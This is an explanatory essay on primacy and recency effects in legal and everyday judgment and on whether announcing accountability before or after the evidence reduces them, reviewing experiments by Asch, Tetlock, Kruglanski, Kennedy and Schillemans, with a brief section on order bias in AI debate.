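# Timing of Accountability and Suspended Judgment as Remedies for Primacy Effects

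## Why the order of arguments can change a verdict

People who judge a criminal case, a job candidate or a public dispute usually hear the material in sequence, and the order can influence their conclusions. Psychologists call this an order effect when the same material leads to a different final judgment only because its order changed. A primacy effect occurs when material has more influence if it comes earlier, and a recency effect occurs when it has more influence if it comes later. Much of the research concerns courtrooms, where procedural rules fix who speaks first and last.

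Researchers have proposed several remedies for primacy, including warning judges before they hear the evidence that they will have to justify their verdict, asking them to form no view until they have heard everything, and choosing whether they report a judgment after each item or only once at the end. How well each remedy works depends on what causes primacy and on whether the judge shows it at all.

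### The basic experiment

The standard experiment randomly divides judges into two groups and gives both the same two blocks of material, A and B. One group receives A first and the other receives B first. Because only the order differs, a reliable difference between the groups' final judgments is an order effect. If A favours the defendant and B the prosecution, primacy produces more acquittals in the group that received A first, and recency produces more in the group that received B first. The experiment cannot show which group is nearer the truth, and it would find no difference if both were badly wrong by the same amount.

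In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, the social psychologist Solomon Asch (1946) reported a famous early experiment on order, using lists of character traits. He told 34 students that a person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and gave another 24 students the same words in reverse. Each student wrote a short sketch of the person and picked fitting qualities from a checklist of opposites. Most of those who heard "intelligent" first described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of those who heard "envious" first described someone whose difficulties got in the way of real abilities. The first group also counted "impulsive" and "critical", from the middle of the list, in the person's favour, while the second group counted them against the person.

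Asch then read both versions to another 24 students, starting with the unfavourable order, and collected a sketch after each. Fourteen said their impression had changed. Ten reported no change, and some of them explained that they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. Asch does not say how many, and people can be wrong about how they reached a view, but their explanation is an early hint that withholding judgment might protect against primacy.

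Five later experiments with 2,882 people, reported in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019), confirmed the effect for trait lists but found it to be small. It can disappear when people have richer material to judge. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) covers judgments of people's actual behaviour over several situations, and the later situations matched the overall impression more closely than the earlier ones did. Six adjectives leave much to the listener's imagination, which may be why the first ones have so much influence.

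### Why order should not matter

The case for calling an order effect an error rests on simple arithmetic. Let a judge's credence be the probability the judge assigns to a claim, and let the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence be how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio of each new item:

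final odds = starting odds × ratio of first item × ratio of second item

A judge who starts at a credence of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. Evidence with a ratio of 1/4 then brings the odds back to 1 to 1. In the reverse order, the judge's credence falls to 0.2 and then returns to 0.5. The final credence is the same because multiplication gives the same product in either order. So a judge who leans one way halfway through has made no mistake yet, and any mistake would lie in how the judge handles the remaining evidence.

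Giving one of the two items only half its proper strength (the square root of its ratio, so that 4 becomes 2 and 1/4 becomes 1/2) is enough to produce either bias:

| Judge | Final credence, favourable item first | Final credence, unfavourable item first |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both items fully | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives the later item half strength (primacy) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Gives the earlier item half strength (recency) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

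Evidence often lacks the fixed, independent strength that the example assumes for each item. If two witnesses compared notes beforehand, whichever testifies second adds little to the first, but the two statements together still support the same conclusion in either order. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) states the general point that the probability of guilt given two pieces of evidence must be the same whichever piece comes first. It adds that one can always make a judge's verdicts consistent by treating the order itself as a further piece of evidence, but that this is an after-the-fact repair, since it gives no guidance on whether to expect primacy, recency or neither.

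Order can be evidence when someone chose it. A speaker who puts "vicious" first in a description may mean that it matters most, in which case it is sensible for a listener to give it extra weight. Sullivan tested this explanation by telling some participants that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had ordered it at random. If listeners were drawing inferences about the speaker's priorities, the computer's list should have produced less primacy, but Sullivan found no evidence that they were drawing such inferences.

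A more serious exception arises when a later speech answers an earlier one. Suppose the prosecutor speaks first and the defender rebuts the prosecutor's main point. If they swap places, the defender has nothing yet to rebut and the prosecutor does, so both speeches change. The judge then weighs different material and may rationally reach a different verdict. This problem arises constantly in court, where whoever speaks last can reply without being answered. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) points out that American federal procedure lets the prosecution close, the defence respond and the prosecution rebut, while German law guarantees the defendant the last word. In *Ordering Proof* (2015), the legal scholar Mark Spottswood notes that hearing the other side's case before choosing a response may offset the disadvantage of going second, though he calls this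 speculative. Experimenters can reorder texts without changing them, but swapping live speakers tests the effects of position and the chance to reply together.

### Three explanations of primacy

Suppose a juror hears early on that the defendant had a strong motive, and later hears a witness give the defendant an alibi. The alibi might have too little effect because the juror is tired and only half listening. Or the juror may listen closely but, already suspicious, assume the witness is a loyal friend who is lying. Or the juror may believe the witness and feel vaguely troubled, but never ask who else could have done it. These three cases look the same from the outside but call for different remedies.

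The simplest explanation is that attention falls over time. People attend more to what comes first, according to the introductory psychology text from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, and Spottswood similarly argues that judges and juries in typical trials remember early proof more easily. On this account, later material loses weight whether it agrees with the opening or contradicts it. The natural remedy is to make the judge work on every item, for instance by asking for a judgment after each one.

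Asch argued instead that the opening terms create an impression and that listeners interpret later terms to fit it where they can. In one experiment, he split the six-word list in half and told 52 students that the halves described two different people. After they had formed both impressions, he revealed that all six words belonged to one person. Thirty-two of the students had difficulty combining them, mostly because the halves seemed to contradict each other. Among 24 students who had heard the six words as one description from the start, only nine reported difficulty, and only two mentioned a contradiction. Fading attention does not obviously explain why the same words were harder to combine when students had first formed a separate impression from the later ones.

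Consumer research provides firmer evidence. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments in which people chose between two unfamiliar restaurants and rated how far each new fact favoured one or the other. Compared with a control group's ratings, theirs tilted towards whichever restaurant was ahead at the time. Researchers call this predecisional distortion because it happens before the person decides. It can determine the final choice. In an experiment by Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006), described in the same paper, the facts were arranged to give one of two brands an early lead, and roughly 70 per cent of participants ended up choosing that brand. Bond and colleagues' own three experiments found the same tilt when people evaluated a single product with no rival. If distortion causes the order effect, paying more attention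 to late evidence may not help much, since an attentive judge can misread it too. It would be better to prevent the early leaning, as an instruction to suspend judgment tries to do.

The remaining account is that a judge who already has a satisfactory answer may stop looking for others, or look only for support for it. Bond and colleagues cite evidence that people who form an opinion from the earliest information may actively avoid later information that conflicts with it. Spottswood points to a review of high-stakes errors in medicine, firefighting and military combat, a number of which came from sticking with an attractive first hypothesis as contrary evidence accumulated. Jurors have to hear both sides, but they can still stop considering other explanations of the facts. On this account, the obvious remedy is to give them a reason to keep considering alternatives, such as expecting to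 defend the verdict to someone whose views they don't know. Tetlock's 1983 murder-case experiment tested that idea.

Bond and colleagues stress that several of these mechanisms may contribute to the same primacy effect. A remedy that works in one experiment may therefore fail in another where a different mechanism is the main cause.

### Mock trials and the pull of the last word

Primacy effects do not always occur, as the courtroom studies show most clearly. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, tested an earlier claim that recency effects are pervasive in criminal trials. He argued that previous experiments had simulated courtroom protocol poorly, so he kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. Simulated jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the strongest incriminating witnesses and the strongest parts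 of their testimony came first.

Costabile and Klein (2005) found the reverse, according to Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*. Mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts when the last witness gave a critical piece of incriminating evidence than when the first witness did. How well jurors recalled that evidence seems to explain part of the effect. Another series of studies, *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021), used a written homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. Jurors convicted more often when the last piece was strong. This held whether fingerprints were strong and DNA weak or the reverse, so the result did not depend on one persuasive type of evidence. A final study, with a different trial and six pieces of evidence, tested specifically for a primacy effect and found none.

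In the second of two experiments by Engel and colleagues, 332 participants judged a theft from a company safe and could see each piece of evidence only once. Among those not asked for a provisional view, the average estimated probability of guilt was about 54 per cent when the incriminating evidence came first, about 69 per cent when it came last, and in between when the order was mixed. Verdicts moved in the same direction. In the first experiment, with 221 participants, the order clearly affected estimates, but its direct effect on verdicts was too weak to distinguish from chance.

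Legal training does not remove order effects. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of real Polish cases to judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people, and found order effects in every group, with no sign that the professionals were less prone to them. *Law and order effects* describes a study of 407 law students that found recency, although the researchers had predicted primacy. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports order effects in language models too. Given the same Polish cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both rated guilt higher when the incriminating half came last, though the difference was smaller for GPT-5.2.

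Troop and Lagnado (2025) review the field in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* and describe the results as mixed, with most studies finding recency. Spottswood nevertheless expects primacy in real American trials. He argues that recency requires a lot of difficult evidence and an immediate decision, whereas real jurors decide after a pause for instructions and other business. This is plausible, and if he is right, many laboratory results are a poor guide to actual courts, but the question is unsettled, so he proposes field experiments. Engel and colleagues suggest why the direction is so hard to predict. People make sense of conflicting evidence by building a coherent story, and this process can favour either early or late evidence. An early story can absorb later facts, or a late fact can draw so much attention that people rebuild the story around it. The best-known attempt to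 predict which effect will occur is Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992), which bases its predictions on the task and on how often the judge has to respond.

This disagreement matters to anyone choosing a remedy. A remedy that doubles the weight of the later item would correct the primacy-prone judge in the table, bringing the final credence back to 0.50 in both orders. But it would move the judge who weighed both items correctly to 0.20 in one order and 0.80 in the other, a larger order effect than the one it corrected. A recency-prone judge would end up at 0.11 and 0.89.

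### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or another model. It typically knows less than the debaters and may lack the expertise, time or source documents to check the answer alone. Researchers study debate as a way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, in the hope that each debater will expose the other's errors. The judge receives the arguments in sequence, so either bias could decide the outcome. But the debaters also reply to each other, so changing who opens changes what both of them argue. A different verdict could therefore come from the judge's bias or from the new arguments. When no one can check the answer, researchers also cannot tell which of the two verdicts was right.

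## Accountability announced before or after the evidence

Psychologists have tested whether accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else, keeps people considering alternatives to their first explanation. It has helped mainly when people learned of it before seeing any evidence.

### When the judge learns of it

Suppose a juror will have to explain a verdict to a stranger. The court could tell the juror this before the first witness appears (pre-exposure accountability), after the last witness finishes but before the juror votes (post-exposure accountability), or after the juror votes (postdecisional accountability).

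| Type of accountability | Has the judge already seen the evidence? | Has the judge already stated a view? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-exposure | No | No |
| Post-exposure | Yes | No |
| Postdecisional | Yes | Yes |

Post-exposure accountability is announced after the evidence but before people commit to a judgment, while postdecisional accountability is announced after they commit. The two are easy to confuse because both come after the evidence, but a juror who has already voted would have to admit to a change of mind, whereas one who has said nothing can still change sides unnoticed. The field's terms add to the confusion. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, use "predecisional" for people who learn of accountability before seeing the evidence, but the word literally also covers people who learn of it after the evidence and before deciding.

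Accountability after a decision can make judgment worse. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) on people in charge of a failing policy. Those who had little job security and answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to commit more resources to the policy. Accountable participants also found it harder than unaccountable ones to write off what they had already spent and to admit a mistake.

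### The murder case

Philip Tetlock compared announcing accountability before and after the evidence in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983). In his study, 72 students acted as jurors in the case of a Mr Grey, a murder suspect. Some received the incriminating evidence first, and others received the exculpatory evidence first.

He combined these orders with three conditions, summarised in *Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020). Some participants learned before the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment, others learned this only afterwards, and a control group did not expect to justify anything. Participants had two minutes to think about the evidence before they had to recall it.

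Participants in the control group judged Grey more severely when the incriminating evidence came first, which is a primacy effect. So did those who learned that they were accountable only after seeing the evidence. Among those who learned this beforehand, the order of the evidence made no significant difference to their judgment of his guilt. According to a later summary in Tetlock and Boettger, accountability also improved recall of the evidence.

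Better recall suggests that accountable people listened more closely, but a juror can listen closely and still interpret late evidence to fit an early suspicion. Tetlock and colleagues say that accountable people in the murder case became more willing to attend to all the evidence. They say these people also became more willing to revise a first impression when later evidence contradicted it, which would help such a juror.

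*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* suggests that the two-minute pause may have contributed to the primacy effect, after experiments modelled on Tetlock's in which participants answered at once and showed recency. If so, Tetlock tested accountability in a setting that favoured the bias it was supposed to correct. That is a reasonable way to test a remedy, but it does not show how early accountability would affect people who favour later evidence.

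### What the timing implies about how accountability works

Accountability could reduce an order effect by changing what people say they think or by changing how they actually think. Tetlock and Mellers draw this distinction in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Suppose jurors who hear the prosecution evidence first privately put the probability of guilt at 70 per cent, and those who hear it last put it at 50. If both groups expect questions and move their answers halfway towards a safe 60, they will report 65 and 55. This halves the order effect without changing how anyone weighs the evidence.

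Tetlock's late announcement makes it possible to tell these apart. The argument runs as follows:

1. By the time they judged Grey, the participants who had learned early and those who had learned late all expected to justify their judgment.
2. If this expectation affected only the answers people were willing to give, it should have reduced primacy equally in both groups.
3. It reduced primacy only among those who had learned early.
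4. The expectation must therefore have changed something that happened before the late group learned of it, which means while people were taking in the evidence.

This is a good argument against the idea that accountable jurors merely slanted their answers, but a weaker argument that accountability can do nothing after the evidence has been presented. People who learn only then that they are accountable have to rely on their memories. A juror who dismissed an alibi witness as a loyal friend may later remember only that a friend lied for the defendant. An announcement at that point might make the juror as willing to reconsider as an earlier one would, but the juror would no longer have a reliable memory of the testimony.

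On this rival account, the late announcement failed because the evidence was no longer available. Tetlock's three conditions cannot settle whether this is right, but the account could be tested by adding a fourth group that learns of its accountability late and then rereads the whole file. If primacy disappeared in that group, what mattered would be having the evidence at hand while feeling accountable, and an early announcement would be only one way to arrange that.

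The argument also assumes that both announcements created equally strong expectations. People who learn early have longer to imagine having to defend themselves, while people who learn at the last minute may give it little thought or not quite believe it. In that case, the late group's primacy effect would reflect the weakness of the announcement as well as its timing.

Another possibility is that the early announcement worked only by making the task seem more important, and that any incentive to try harder would have worked too. However, Tetlock and colleagues cite findings that raising the importance of a judgment makes overconfidence worse, whereas accountability reduces it. Having to answer possible objections therefore seems to have an effect that general effort does not, although this evidence concerns overconfidence and not primacy.

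Then there is the size of the sample. Seventy-two people divided among three accountability conditions and at least two orders make groups of twelve or fewer on average. With twelve people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two group averages is about 0.41 standard deviations:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.41 standard deviations

Even if the two groups warned early had given exactly the same average rating, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.8 standard deviations in either direction, which psychologists usually call a large effect. So the data are compatible with early accountability having removed primacy altogether, as summaries of the experiment often say, but also with a good deal of it remaining.

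The contrast between the conditions is better supported. *Sample Instructions and questionnaires for Study 1*, the supplement to the paper by Pantazi and colleagues, compares the order effect among participants warned early with the average order effect in the other two conditions. The effect size, Cohen's f, is 0.49, and 0.40 is conventionally considered large. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, small experiments that reach significance tend to overstate the true effect, so 0.49 is better read as evidence that timing mattered than as an estimate of how much.

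### Predicting test answers and judging essay writers

In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) repeated the comparison of early and late announcements with a task that had right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire, then predicted how the same people had answered another 16. Some participants believed that all their responses would be anonymous. Others learned, either before or after they saw the first set of answers, that they would have to justify their responses.

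Those who learned early made more accurate predictions than either of the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They also formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, noting different sides of a person and how those sides were connected. People who learned late did not share these benefits.

Unlike in the murder case, the researchers could measure accuracy by comparing each prediction with the test-taker's actual answer. Tetlock and Boettger report that the complexity of people's impressions accounted statistically for the gains in accuracy and in confidence. This fits the view that early accountability works by changing how people think, but it does not prove it, since whatever made people's impressions more complex might have improved their predictions in some other way.

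Another experiment by Tetlock, *A Social Check on the Fundamental Attribution Error* (1985), concerned a different mistake, which psychologists call overattribution. People who read an essay tend to assume that the writer believes what it argues, even when the writer's situation would explain the content just as well, as when a teacher has assigned a student one side of a question. Tetlock found that accountability reduced overattribution by making readers more sensitive to the pressures on the writer. Tetlock and Boettger include this among the cases in which accountability before a decision protected people from a well-known bias.

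The essay task also helps separate justifying a view from merely passing it on. In some experiments, people expect to tell their impressions to someone with no independent knowledge of the subject. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this expectation increases overattribution, whereas accountability decreases it. A simple, confident story is enough for a listener who knows nothing, but it makes sense to prepare for objections from someone who may know as much as the speaker.

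Early accountability also failed in an experiment that borrowed Tetlock's design. Pantazi and colleagues asked 71 psychology students to act as judges and listen to two police reports about robberies. Each report contained 27 true statements and seven false ones. One speaker read the true statements and another the false ones, and the students knew which was which. The false statements made the crime look worse in one report and milder in the other. Students who ignored the false statements should have treated the two defendants alike.

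Some students learned at the start that they would have to justify their judgments on camera, others learned this after hearing the reports, and a control group was never asked for a justification. If early accountability makes people process information more critically, the students who learned early should have been best at setting the false statements aside. The difference in severity between the two defendants was smallest in that group, at 0.71 points, compared with 1.15 in the late group and 0.97 in the control group. But with only 23 or 24 people in a group, chance could easily produce gaps of this size.

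Their memories, meanwhile, were worse:

| Error in the memory test | Learned early | Learned late | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered a false statement as true | 27% | 17% | 22% |
| Remembered a true statement as false | 11% | 6% | 2% |

The students who learned early were also worse than the other groups at recognising when a statement had not appeared in the reports. According to the supplement, accountability, if anything, backfired. The pace may be one reason. Each report lasted less than two minutes, or about three seconds per statement, and the students also had to keep track of who was speaking. Rehearsing a justification may have taken attention away from listening. The result suggests that accountability does not always help people take in evidence better. They may try to, but a fast or demanding presentation can prevent it.

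### Thinking before and after taking a stand

Tetlock explains these patterns with what he calls the social contingency model. He assumes that people prefer to make up their minds with as little effort as possible, and that how they respond to accountability depends on their social situation. People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing. People who don't know, and haven't yet taken a position, have to consider what different critics might say, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position would look weak or foolish if they abandoned it, so they put most of their effort into defending it, which he calls defensive bolstering.

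Tetlock and colleagues tested the model with 325 participants and four political issues of the day: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. In a quarter of the conditions, participants were promised complete confidentiality. In the others, they expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. They either knew nothing about that person's politics or knew that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

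Participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on the issues, and they rated each policy on scales such as "foolish" to "wise". Half wrote their thoughts before rating the policies and half afterwards. The ratings committed participants to their views, since they signed their names and expected the discussion partner to see the ratings.

This experiment compared thinking before taking a stand with thinking after it, which makes it a test of why commitment matters. Unlike the experiments on Mr Grey and the personality questionnaire, it did not compare pre-exposure with post-exposure accountability, because all accountable participants knew from the beginning that they were accountable.

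Two coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a measure of how a person reasons and not of which side the person takes. It has two components. Differentiation is the recognition that a question has more than one side or dimension. Integration is the drawing of connections between them. Scores run from 1 to 7:

- A score of 1 means neither. One participant called capital punishment barbaric, said a civilised society does not kill to avenge crimes, and could not see why anyone disagreed.
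- A score of 3 means differentiation without integration. Another participant felt that some crimes cry out for execution but worried about killing an innocent person, and left the two thoughts side by side.
- A score of 5 adds some integration. A third participant explained the disagreement by contrasting how victims and criminals see punishment, and then supported execution only for especially vicious crimes with no doubt about guilt.
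- A score of 7 requires complex connections among several considerations. Nobody reached it.

The average scores were as follows:

| Audience | Thoughts written before taking a stand | Thoughts written after taking a stand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants who wrote before taking a stand, for an audience whose views they did not know, produced the most complex thoughts of any group. The benefit therefore requires that people not know their audience's views. The same audience reduced complexity when people had already taken a stand. They averaged 1.39, compared with 1.64 for people who answered to nobody.

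The top row helps to explain the defensive reaction. With no audience, whether people wrote before or after giving their ratings made no significant difference to how complex their thinking was, although Tetlock and his co-authors had expected that committing to a position would simplify it even in private. Thinking became simpler only when people had both taken a position and expected to defend it.

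The thoughts participants listed also suggest defensive bolstering. Most participants were liberal, and those who had already taken a stand listed an average of 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 among those who had not. Their thoughts also matched their ratings more closely, with a correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal ratings of 0.74, compared with 0.60.

The average ratings give little sign that people facing an unknown audience had simply moved to the middle of the scale, where they were least likely to offend anyone. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, these participants averaged 4.68, compared with 4.80 for those with no audience. An average can stay much the same when ratings move towards the centre from both ends, but the participants' written thoughts had changed as well, and they believed those were confidential.

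People who knew their audience's politics did adjust their opinions if they wrote down their thoughts first. They averaged 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one, where higher numbers are more liberal. Those who gave their ratings straight away showed no significant shift. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to agree with their audience almost automatically to avoid effort. They concluded that people had tried to see the issue as their future partner would, and had partly persuaded themselves.

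The experiment provides limited evidence about primacy, because participants drew on opinions they may have held for years and did not receive evidence in sequence. The gain in complexity was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and an average of 2.05 is still below the score for clearly recognising two sides. A more complex view of capital punishment is also not necessarily more accurate.

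Even so, the results help explain the murder case. Jurors who learned late that they were accountable had missed the chance to consider the evidence with critics in mind, but they had not yet given a verdict they needed to defend. The model gives no strong reason to expect them to differ much from the control group, and both groups showed primacy. If the jurors had announced a verdict before learning they were accountable, the model would predict stronger primacy.

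The experiment also suggests that announcing accountability early offers no lasting protection. The participants who stated their position first became defensive even though they had known about the discussion from the start. Similarly, a juror might learn before the trial that she will have to explain her verdict to a stranger, but if she announces a provisional verdict halfway through, she may spend the rest of the trial defending it.

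### Paying attention to the wrong things

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) organised their review of the field, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, partly around when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

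Tetlock and Boettger showed how accountability can make bias worse. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict, among other things, the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only that he studied either three or 31 hours a week. Others also learned facts with no predictive value, such as that he played tennis a few times a month and described himself as cheerful. Such details usually make people's predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

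Under Bayes' rule, irrelevant facts should change nothing. An irrelevant fact is equally probable whether or not Robert gets good grades, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If his study habits have raised the odds of good grades to 4 to 1, multiplying by 1 leaves them at 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. Someone who lowers their credence to 0.7 on hearing about the tennis has made a mistake.

Accountable participants made this mistake more than unaccountable ones did. They used more of the information but were no better at telling which of it was useful.

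The experiment was also a second test of whether accountability merely makes people cautious in what they say. If it did, accountable participants should have avoided extreme predictions whatever they had read. Tetlock and Boettger therefore gave some participants more relevant facts that all pointed the same way, such as that the hard-working Robert found his courses extremely interesting. Accountable participants responded more strongly to these facts than unaccountable ones did, which is hard to explain as caution. The evidence is modest, with only ten people in each group, but it supports the same conclusion as the murder case without relying on a late announcement of accountability.

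When a judge hears two sides in turn, the value of early accountability therefore depends partly on what the later speaker says. If the later speech contains a strong point that a complacent judge would have missed, closer attention brings the verdict nearer to what the evidence supports. If the speech is mostly padding, an accountable judge may become less sure of a conclusion that was already right.

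## Later tests of accountability against order effects

Researchers who followed Tetlock mostly compared accountable people with unaccountable ones. This comparison can show whether accountability reduces an order effect, but not whether people need to learn they are accountable before they see the evidence. The researchers found primacy in some experiments, as Tetlock did with his jurors, and recency in others.

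### Primacy under time pressure and fatigue

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, treated primacy as a case of what they called epistemic freezing. A person who freezes on a judgment becomes less aware of other plausible explanations and of conflicting evidence. They thought freezing also explained ethnic stereotyping and anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to a number seen first.

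If people freeze in order to be done with a question, they should freeze sooner when hurried and later when they fear being wrong. In three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, Kruglanski and Freund tested whether time pressure increases primacy and whether expecting to be evaluated reduces it. They also predicted that time pressure would matter more to people who feared evaluation, because those people would otherwise keep weighing the evidence, while people who don't mind being wrong settle early anyway.

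*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* describes three further experiments on primacy, which strongly confirmed the researchers' hypotheses and supported the 1983 findings. In some of them, the experimenters created fear of error by varying how much a mistake would harm the person being judged. This complicates Tetlock's explanation, because people can worry about harming someone without expecting to justify their judgment. If that worry is enough to reduce primacy, a general fear of being wrong may have protected Tetlock's jurors, rather than preparation for critics. The earlier finding that higher stakes make overconfidence worse seems to conflict with this, but primacy and overconfidence are different errors and may respond differently.

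The prediction about time pressure also suggests that accountability needs time to work. This might help explain why accountability failed in the experiment by Pantazi and colleagues, in which students heard a new statement roughly every three seconds. However, that experiment concerned false information rather than order.

Tiredness appears to increase primacy much as a deadline does. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, studied students who had just sat a long final examination. Their impressions of another person showed more primacy than those of students who were not tired, but this difference disappeared when students were accountable for their impressions. Accountability therefore removed the extra primacy that came with fatigue, but it may not have removed primacy altogether, since both groups could still have shown the same amount.

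Webster and colleagues consider two reasons why tired people rely on first impressions. Thinking may feel like more effort, so they want to settle the question, or they may have less mental capacity left. The effect of accountability favours the first explanation, since expecting to justify an impression does not make anyone less tired. It is not decisive, because a tired student may still have enough capacity for a short task and need only a reason to use it. In practice, accountability can motivate a judge who would rather not think any further, but it may do little for one who lacks the capacity to do so.

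### Recency and the biases that effort can cure

Auditors collect evidence piece by piece and routinely have to defend their conclusions. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, tested whether accountability would reduce recency among auditors and MBA students. It eliminated recency among the students, but the auditors showed none even without accountability. Kennedy suggested that the auditors were applying habits they had formed in a profession that holds them accountable.

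She had predicted the result for recency from a distinction between two sources of bias:

- Effort-related biases, which the summary of her dissertation calls strategic, arise when people save themselves work at the expense of accuracy. Accountability makes the extra work more worthwhile, so it should reduce them.
- Data-related biases arise from the way people use what they know or have in front of them. Accountability does not change a person's knowledge, memory or information, so it should not help.

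Kennedy's example of a data-related bias was the curse of knowledge, the difficulty people have in ignoring what they know when they judge how things would look without that knowledge. For instance, an auditor who knows that a company later collapsed may find it hard to see how anyone could have missed the warning signs. As Kennedy had predicted, accountability did not reduce this bias in either group.

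Two biases provide only limited evidence for a general theory. The distinction is also useful only if researchers can classify a bias before testing whether accountability reduces it. Otherwise, "effort-related" just means that accountability worked. The distinction does help in comparing explanations of primacy, because accountability should correct primacy caused by fading attention or by giving up the search for alternatives, but perhaps not primacy caused by interpreting late evidence to fit an early suspicion.

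### Regulators and judges

In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, Thomas Schillemans adapted Tetlock's experiment for people who judge cases professionally. He replaced the murder with the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation. Participants had to advise the authorities on how likely it was that the chief executive had mismanaged the organisation. They read 18 pieces of information, nine suggesting mismanagement and nine suggesting the opposite. They had limited time and could not take notes or go back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their advice from memory.

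The first two samples were 86 undergraduates and 77 professional regulators. Both showed a recency effect, judging the executive more harshly when the nine incriminating pieces came last. The effect was slightly larger among the professionals, so a job that involves judging others did not protect them in the way Kennedy thought it had protected her auditors. But regulators may be a poor comparison. Schillemans notes that people often take regulators' independence to mean that regulators should not have to answer to anyone, whereas auditors are used to defending their work.

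The professionals remembered the case more accurately than the students, who made about twice as many mistakes. Almost half of the professionals made no mistakes, compared with only 8 per cent of the students. So better memory for the evidence did not go together with a smaller order effect.

Schillemans attributes the recency effect to the lack of Tetlock's two-minute pause. In his view, primacy and recency both come largely from inattentive, low-effort judgment, and the delay determines which one appears. If so, accountability should reduce either one. But his experiments also differed from Tetlock's in the case and the participants, and he did not vary the delay. Giving all participants the same case and making half of them wait two minutes would test the explanation directly.

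Some participants in these two samples were told before receiving the evidence that an outside expert or their own organisation would assess their judgment. This had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes. The notice appeared among the other information, and discussions afterwards showed that some participants had missed or disregarded it. Schillemans therefore recruited a third sample of 85 judges and other legal professionals, and told the accountable group that they would have to explain themselves face to face to the peers and professors at their workshop. The accountable group spent longer on the task, recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than the unaccountable group. They were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other in writing rather than list them.

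The article's abstract says that accountability also improved judgment by removing recency, but the article reports no test of whether order mattered less to accountable people than to unaccountable ones. It shows recency in the two samples where the accountability notice failed, and better recall in the third, where the notice worked. Better recall cannot stand in for the missing test, because the regulators remembered more than the students and still showed recency. Nor would it be enough to find no recency in the third sample as a whole, since judges might differ from regulators for other reasons. The claim requires a comparison of two differences:

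reduction in order effect = order effect without accountability − order effect with accountability

The third sample was also too small to measure this well. If the 85 participants were spread evenly over two orders and two levels of accountability, each group had about 21 people. The standard error of the reduction would then be:

standard deviation × √(4/21) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

A 95 per cent confidence interval would extend almost 0.9 standard deviations either way. Even if accountability completely removed an order effect of half a standard deviation, the experiment would usually fail to distinguish this from chance. The Accountable Governance research project's website has a more cautious summary of the findings, in which accountability "may improve" these aspects of judgment.

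All accountable participants in these experiments learned of their accountability before receiving the evidence. The experiments therefore test whether early accountability works, but not whether a late announcement would have worked as well. Kennedy's summary likewise reports the effects of accountability without separating early from late announcements.

### Coherence shifts

Some distortions may happen as people make sense of a case, however hard they try. Suppose a juror hears that the defendant's fingerprints match those on the weapon and later hears an alibi. The two seem incompatible, so if the fingerprints look convincing, the alibi starts to look false. A juror who believes the alibi may also begin to doubt the earlier fingerprint evidence. The result is a coherence shift, in which people's ratings of separate pieces of evidence change until they agree with one another and with the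 verdict the person is moving towards. Predecisional distortion affects how people interpret new evidence, whereas a coherence shift can also change their view of evidence they have already assessed.

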